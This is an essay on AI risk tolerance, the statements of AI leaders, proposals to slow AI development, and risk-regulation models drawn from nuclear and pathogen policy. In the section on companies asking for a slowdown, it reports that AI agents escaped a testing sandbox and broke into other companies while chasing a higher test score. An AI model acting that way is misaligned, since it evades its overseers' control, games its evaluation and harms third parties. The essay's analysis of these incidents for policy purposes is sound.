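Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has become more openly worried. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he called the coming gains from faster science and higher productivity "enormous" and mentioned only briefly that a small misalignment could do great harm when hundreds of millions of people use a system. In OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman still described it as "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing treatments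 for disease, new businesses and national security, but they also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

A week later, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reported Altman's predictions of nanobots, a space elevator and a cure for the common cold. In the same podcast interview, Altman discussed full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. He said his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people afterwards was "not super-high", and he concluded that the process needs limits. He gave no figure for the risk and did not argue that the cures would justify it.

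Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, came closer to making that argument. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that even if AI had a stop button, perhaps nobody should press it, because the most likely outcome is unprecedented abundance for everyone. The interviewer reminded him of his earlier estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe and asked whether he would board a rocket with the same chance of exploding. He said yes, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026). In September he put the chance of a bad outcome at about 10%, according to the Russian outlet Life.ru's *Личный R2-D2 вместо восстания машин* (2026). That is within his earlier range, so he may not have changed his mind.

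The most likely outcome is a poor guide to a decision like this. The chance of surviving one round of Russian roulette is five in six, so survival is the most likely outcome there too. The rocket comparison also leaves out everyone who never agreed to take the risk.

Musk also said he was carrying on because he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. If that is true, he can only try to make a bad outcome less likely, as he says. But in his remark about the stop button, he imagined that AI could be stopped, so that remark is better evidence of his tolerance for risk.

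In most of Jones's calculations, longer lives justify accepting far more extinction risk than even infinite wealth does, so the argument for accepting a 10% risk depends mostly on cures.

### What AI has delivered so far

Some of the leaders' predictions have come true. Altman wrote in 2025 that the following year would probably bring systems capable of novel insights. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) describes the shock this caused among mathematicians. It would therefore be unwise to dismiss the promise of cures as salesmanship.

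Medicine has moved more slowly. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its diagnostic system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to the company's own account, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the AI correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials, and 80% of more typical emergency cases, against 47% for the physicians. This is a large improvement in diagnosis, and earlier diagnosis could save many lives. But the cases were simulated, and many patients with a correct diagnosis have a disease that nobody can cure.

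Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. On 9 September 2026, Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, usually the last stage before approval. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

Amodei's forecast is demanding on that timetable. If other drugs also need at least three years for final trials and approval, cures for most major diseases would have to enter Phase 3 by about 2028 to arrive within five years of his essay, or by about 2033 to arrive within ten. AI may find candidate drugs much faster than people and may also shorten trials, but researchers will still have to wait to see whether a treatment for a slowly progressing disease works.

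In an August 2026 interview, covered in the Chinese article *Sam Altman最新访谈* (虎嗅网, 2026), Altman admitted that he had expected GPT-4 to transform the software industry quickly when it appeared in 2023, and that he had underestimated the inertia of companies and people. He said he still copied and pasted text and kept a to-do list as he had for twenty years, even though OpenAI's own coding agent could do much of this for him. The promised growth may still come, but knowing what AI can do is not enough to predict how the economy will use it.

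Insilico found its drug and Microsoft built its diagnostic system with existing methods. Neither result required an AI that improves itself without people. The additional benefit of racing towards superintelligence would therefore be extra cures or earlier ones. Some of those cures may be impossible without far more capable AI, but the leaders do not say in their essays how many.

### Companies that asked for a slowdown

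These companies have also shown some caution in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He later said that developers might have to slow down so society has time to adapt.

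A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that AI "could help create a dramatically better future", but that companies might be close to automating AI research and could lose the ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, although they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

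The signers blamed competition, rather than the size of the expected benefits, for their inability to slow down alone. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described a "deadly race" that no single participant was willing to leave. This fits the race models discussed earlier, in which cautious developers take risks because their rivals do. The explanation is convenient for the signers because they are paid to keep racing, but their willingness to accept limits on everyone is some evidence that they believe it.

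In September Amodei went further and called for the whole industry to slow down. He said that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of powerful AI. He changed his mind because of the speed at which AI was now helping to build its successors and the break-in by OpenAI's agents. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, had opposed the idea two days earlier.

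Anthropic then took some steps on its own. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Constantin reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers (*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Amodei announced all this less than two weeks after the company went public, when slower releases could have worried its new investors.

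He also proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit models to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. The government could block a release, or even training, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

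These measures may delay AI progress less than they seem to. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives estimates by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a much longer slowdown. The six-week delay has little effect in the group's model because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. During each wait, researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

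| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
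| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" by pacing. By these estimates, a 60-day wait would gain about a third of a year, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about a tenth. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

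The estimates come from a model of something that has never happened, and Lifland thinks his figure for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. The estimates also measure only how long dangerous capabilities are postponed. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of an AI model even if it did not postpone those capabilities.

A short delay would also sacrifice few of the benefits. At Bostrom's death rate of one in 40 a year, about 0.9% of the people alive today would die during a 126-day delay. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, the delay would be worthwhile for the living if it reduced the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. Someone who believes in both the promised cures and a 10% risk should therefore be willing to wait four months for a fairly modest improvement in safety.

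The deeper disagreement is about how long it will take to reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Amodei expects a year or two of work on current models to reduce the danger greatly. If Lifland is right, slowing down instead of pausing, as Amodei prefers, carries much more risk than Amodei thinks.

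### Why governments rejected or postponed AI rules

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. OpenAI opposed it, warning that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

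Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued partly from the promise of AI, worrying in his veto message about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". But he mainly objected to the bill's design. He argued that smaller models might be just as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for basic tasks. He did not deny the danger, and wrote that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

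Newsom's point about small models supported improving the bill's coverage, but it hardly justified leaving the largest models without such rules. His veto delayed and weakened regulation: a year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

Vice President JD Vance emphasized promised benefits more in his speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Willard Libby of the Atomic Energy Commission had made almost the same complaint about nuclear regulation seventy years earlier.

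Vance also accused established companies of seeking safety rules that would protect them from competitors, and warned other countries against adopting AI from authoritarian governments. The accusation deserves an answer, because a costly rule can keep small firms out of a market, but it doesn't show whether the risk is real. Vance said that not every safety concern should "go out the window", but he did not say how large a danger he would accept.

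The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 puts rivalry first. Its full title begins with "Winning the Race", and its introduction presents global dominance in AI as the aim. Officials also promised new drugs and materials and an industrial revolution, and proposed removing regulations they considered burdensome. Yet the plan also includes tests of frontier models for national security risks, and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen. Officials therefore recognized that AI could do harm, but preferred to manage a few specific dangers while speeding up everything else.

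In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. Makers of some regulated products that contain AI would have until August 2028. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. It also wanted to cut administrative costs and make European firms more competitive.

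A missing standard is a good reason to delay a rule that depends on it, as long as the delay ends once the standard exists. The postponement also has less to do with catastrophic risk than it might seem, because the AI Act's separate duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which include assessing and reducing large-scale risks, already applied from August 2025.

### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

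In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare analysis, concludes that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

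The withdrawal is strong evidence that governments don't always put promised growth ahead of AI risks. An administration that had called regulation a threat to the industry took two of the industry's best products off the market for almost three weeks. Export controls exist mainly to protect national security, so concern about foreign rivals can lead governments to tighten limits on AI as well as loosen them.

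By December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for stricter rules, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the newsletter Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what they demand of developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
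- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening companies' existing liability for harm. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Amodei is right that AI agents could threaten the whole internet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, those measures would start too late to address the danger that worries him most.

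### How much AI risk would the public accept?

Most Americans seem willing to accept slower AI development for more safety. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American technological leadership, surveyed more than 3,000 US adults in 2025. They found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

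Later that year, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults about superhuman AI. 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute's position is a reason to look closely at the survey's wording, but Gallup's partner had different priorities, and the answers to their survey leaned in the same direction.

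Neither survey measured risk tolerance directly. Taken literally, a demand for proof of safety allows no risk, and people seldom hold medicines or cars to that standard. Respondents might also answer differently if the question mentioned a cure for a disease in their own family. Still, the surveys show that a company can't assume the public consents to a 10% chance of disaster, and they suggest that developers lack the majority consent Häggström asks for, even in the United States.

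### Companies, governments and the three checks

Amodei passes part of the first check, because his concern rose in response to evidence that AI was speeding up its own development and that, in a real incident, agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He also revised his view in a direction costly for his company. His confidence that developers can make the risks very small has weaker support. In a January 2026 essay, he argued that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about them fail. Häggström replied that if this experience shows the theories of AI takeover to be wrong, Amodei should explain how. Häggström suspects him of motivated reasoning, driven more by ambition than by money, but offers no direct evidence.

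Governments mostly had no risk estimate for the promised benefits to distort. Newsom's veto message, Vance's speech, the Action Plan and the Commission's proposal contain no figure for the chance of an AI catastrophe, so officials could cite jobs, medicines or lower costs without having to say how much danger these were worth. Omitting the figure is harder to criticise than giving a false one, because critics have nothing specific to refute.

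The companies have become better at considering alternatives. Their leaders used to defend AI by comparing it with no AI, but several now discuss a slower path that would keep most of the benefits. They have not published estimates of how many cures a slower path would delay, or how many cures would require the riskiest systems. The European Commission kept its rules for the most powerful models while delaying others, which was better than keeping or delaying all of them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and a year passed before he approved another rule for the largest models.

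OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins within weeks, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its 1965 accident study for eight years. The US government has been less open about its own AI tests. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that, as of early November 2026, officials would not disclose how the voluntary framework works. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how risky a model can be and still be released to the public.

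## How can a regulator weigh benefits without misjudging danger?

A regulator cannot solve this problem by ignoring benefits. Fischhoff argued that no level of risk is acceptable in itself, because people choose among courses of action and accept a risk only as part of the one they choose. A driver might take an extra risk to pass a slow car, or avoid one by waiting to drive home until well after the bars close. The EPA surveyed official limits on health risks and found no level that was acceptable in every case. Fischhoff thought agencies would have deserved criticism if they had made the same demands of every technology.

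Fischhoff proposed calling a technology acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. The chemical plant in the earlier example would fail this test unless its customers actually compensated the neighbours. He conceded that regulators cannot interview everyone, so they would have to study which trade-offs most people would accept. A developer whose technology failed the test could offer the people at risk a better deal or argue for an exception.

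Governments and researchers have tried or proposed at least five ways to weigh benefits without letting them distort the estimate of danger.

### Separate agencies for promotion and safety

Since Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, the officials who license American reactors have had no duty to promote them. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that British law also protected licensing staff. The HSE licensed nuclear sites and answered to a commission that included employers' representatives, but the commission could not instruct it in any particular licensing case.

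Regulators can still face political pressure after such a division. A British minister could still direct HSE in a specific matter, and one of the ministers who answered to Parliament for nuclear safety was also responsible for trade and industry. In the United States, Congress has kept the two jobs separate, but the NRC says that the 2025 presidential order told it to "cut red tape and enable nuclear energy deployment", so its staff know which result the president wants.

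The best evidence for separating safety regulation from promotion comes from places that had not done so, such as Japan before Fukushima. But the Three Mile Island accident happened under a separate safety agency, so removing a conflict of interest does not make a regulator competent. An agency responsible only for safety may also overlook the harm caused by refusing a project. HSE said that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks HSE had described.

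### Limits that benefits cannot override

HSE wrote its guide because a public inquiry into a proposed reactor, Sizewell B, had recommended publishing tolerable levels of risk. It called a risk tolerable if people would live with it for the sake of a benefit, provided that someone kept it under control and reduced it where possible. The 1992 edition set these levels:

| Yearly risk of death | Meaning |
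|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should face |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should face from a large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for people near a new nuclear power station |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable, with no need for costly improvements |

HSE based its risk limit for workers on the most dangerous jobs that large numbers of people ordinarily accept, such as work at a coal face. Its limit for the public was ten times stricter and happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

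Regulators weigh benefits against costs only when a risk falls between the maximum and the broadly acceptable level. In that range, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding precautions until their cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety they bring. Suppose 1,000 neighbours each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 20,000. A filter that halved the risk would prevent one expected death over 40 years. If officials value a life at £2 million, the company must buy the filter if it costs £2 million, and probably if it costs £3 million, but not if it costs £100 million. If the neighbours' risk were 1 in 5,000, which is above the maximum, the company would have to reduce it whatever the cost, or close the plant.

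These limits protect individuals, so they are a poor guide to global catastrophes. A technology with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing everyone on Earth would just meet the limit for the public, although it would cause about 800,000 expected deaths a year. HSE therefore considered large accidents separately. It compared nuclear power with the industrial sites at Canvey Island and with the risk of floods overtopping the Thames Barrier, and concluded that people might tolerate at most a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a major disaster they had little choice about. Society could reasonably demand more safety from nuclear power, which it could choose to do without.

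In 1988 HSE also suggested a limit for a whole programme of reactors, but by 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant because companies would propose plants one at a time. A limit for each plant does not cap the combined risk. If fifty plants each have a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a serious accident, the yearly chance of an accident at any of them is about 1 in 2,000.

The American safety goals of 1986 compare the risk from nuclear reactors with other risks people face. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, gives the two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most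 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The commission also uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. A hundred reactors that just met it would average one such accident a century.

These goals work differently from the British limits. The commission licenses a plant based on whether it gives the public "adequate protection", a legal standard with no numerical threshold. It uses the numerical goals mainly to screen proposed new requirements for existing reactors. A new requirement should make plants substantially safer and be worth its cost, so the goals restrain the regulator as well as the industry.

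A two-year trial found that earlier safety decisions had generally been consistent with the goals, though this depended on how staff applied them and handled uncertainty. A sample of plants later did better than the goals required, but the commission still considered the risk estimates too uncertain to use as licensing standards. The goals also cover only deaths, so an accident that made a large area uninhabitable but caused few radiation deaths would hardly affect whether a plant met them.

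Critics can fairly say that a fixed limit ignores lives lost to delay. Suppose a new reactor would expose 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000, or 0.2 expected deaths a year, but would replace coal plants whose pollution kills 200 people a year. The British limit would forbid the reactor. This conflict has seldom arisen with nuclear power, because most people near a British plant faced a risk of about one in a million, by HSE's estimate. The conflict could be much more serious for a technology that cannot meet the limit. A legislature could then openly raise the limit after seeing estimates of the deaths from allowing the technology and from forbidding it.

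### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI developers could adopt similar limits. A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable probability of a given harm. Most developers instead use capability thresholds, which require extra precautions once a model can do something dangerous, such as giving useful instructions for making a biological weapon.

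A risk threshold can help a developer decide where to set a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a biological attack. If analysts expect ten groups a year to seek the model's help, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. The developer then has to work out which test results would indicate that much help.

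That last step is very uncertain because there have been few incidents to learn from. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They thought neither kind of decision should follow automatically from a risk threshold until risk estimates improve.

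Setting a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues accept that greater benefits can justify a looser threshold. Other industries offer little guidance on where to set it, because their limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

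Many companies measure only the risk that a model adds to some baseline. If the baseline includes rivals' models, total risk can keep growing without anyone breaking a rule. If ten releases each add one percentage point to the previous total, the risk rises by ten points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still use different baselines.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the resulting definitions are still mostly qualitative or based on capabilities, and that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because the company promised to bring risks to an "acceptable" level without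 defining that level.

Companies that sign the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the European Union's voluntary code of practice agree to specify which risks they will accept and to use those criteria when deciding whether to proceed with a model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk and compare the estimate with measurable tiers defined beforehand. The companies choose the tiers themselves, so they could set limits that are precise but lax.

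### Safer alternatives and old promises

The Oxford researcher Cotton-Barratt wrote that there is a convincing case for avoiding very risky research when safer work would bring the same benefits, but that no natural mechanism enforces this. A regulator or funder can enforce it by requiring applicants to name the best safer alternative and justify only the benefit their own project would add beyond it.

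In 1980, the US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards compared nuclear power with coal to propose a limit on deaths. It cited estimates that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. It proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output, and preferably fewer than two. The 1986 policy kept a general version of this comparison, with the goal that the risks of nuclear power should be "comparable to or less than" those of viable competing technologies. This goal is now much stricter where wind and solar power are viable alternatives, although its wording has not changed.

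A funder can also compare past promises with results. If similar projects have delivered a fifth of the benefits their advocates predicted, a project expected to save 1,000 lives should count as saving 200. If a safer project would save 150, the additional benefit is only 50 lives. The ferret experiments' poor record on vaccines and early warnings should likewise lower expectations of similar work.

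But some benefits arrive late or in an unexpected form. When scientists reconstructed the 1918 flu virus in 2005, critics complained that the promised benefits were vague. The researchers later said that the work had helped the world manage the 2009 flu pandemic. Because they were judging their own project, someone else should check such claims. A funder should also allow enough time before deciding that a promised benefit has failed to appear.

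### Different people for risk and benefit

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed that risk specialists estimate the danger of pathogen research while scientists judge its merit, arguing that the two tasks need different skills. Analysts can list the steps that lead from a laboratory accident to a pandemic and estimate how likely each one is, but often nobody can list what a new experiment might discover. The Gryphon study of gain-of-function research quantified the risks of accidents but described the benefits only in words.

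Outside review has changed official limits. HSE published the comments it received on its 1988 guide, and a public inquiry into another reactor, Hinkley Point C, then examined the guide closely. The inquiry's inspector wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the plant's neighbours, and HSE adopted that figure as its benchmark for new stations. In the United States, the reactor safety committee in 1987 rejected the NRC staff's first plan for using the safety goals, and the commissioners told the staff to revise it in line with the committee's views. The 2026 US policy on pathogen research also relies on independent reviewers.

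Separating the work doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that nobody can easily steer the final figure. But if five assessors each underestimate their stage by half, multiplying their estimates gives a figure 32 times too low. Someone still has to check the whole chain, but publishing it in full could reveal dangerous details.

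### Making developers pay for the risk

Farquhar and colleagues also propose putting a price on the estimated risk and adding it to the cost of the research. Laboratories could buy compulsory liability insurance or pay a charge set by a public body. At present, people outside the laboratory often pay for accidents. After poorly maintained drains caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright in England in 2007, nobody could prove any particular party negligent, and the costs fell on governments, farmers and consumers.

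Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million yearly chance of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the yearly charge should be:

1/1,000,000 × 10,000,000 × $10 million = $100 million

A project that needed $2 million for staff and equipment would cost $102 million once it was charged for its risk, so reviewers should fund it only if they preferred it to about fifty ordinary projects. Equipment that cut the risk tenfold would reduce the charge by $90 million a year. Work on a harmless strain would carry almost no charge, so scientists would have a strong reason to look for safer methods.

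The price is only as reliable as the risk estimate. For the same pandemic, Fouchier's estimate of one in 33 billion would imply a charge of about $3,000, while the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates would imply $10 billion. Competing insurers would have a financial reason to estimate the risk accurately, but Farquhar and colleagues found no functioning market for this kind of insurance. The possible losses are too large, and there are too few customers to pay for developing good risk models.

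They suggest capping liability, much as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear power. But in the example above, a $10 billion cap would reduce the insurer's expected payout to $10,000 a year and remove 99.99% of the price. A public charge could cover the full expected harm, including harm from misuse by terrorists, which courts would struggle to trace to a particular laboratory. However, a public body might face political pressure to set the charge too low, and would lose no profits by doing so.

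Either version could encourage laboratories to hide accidents or move abroad. Farquhar and colleagues suggest forbidding insurers from raising premiums after a reported accident, and having leading journals require proof of insurance. They oppose rigid bans on particular techniques because they think more risk should be tolerated for more important research. But a rich laboratory could then buy permission to endanger people who never agreed to it. A charge would be safer if it applied only to risks below a fixed limit.
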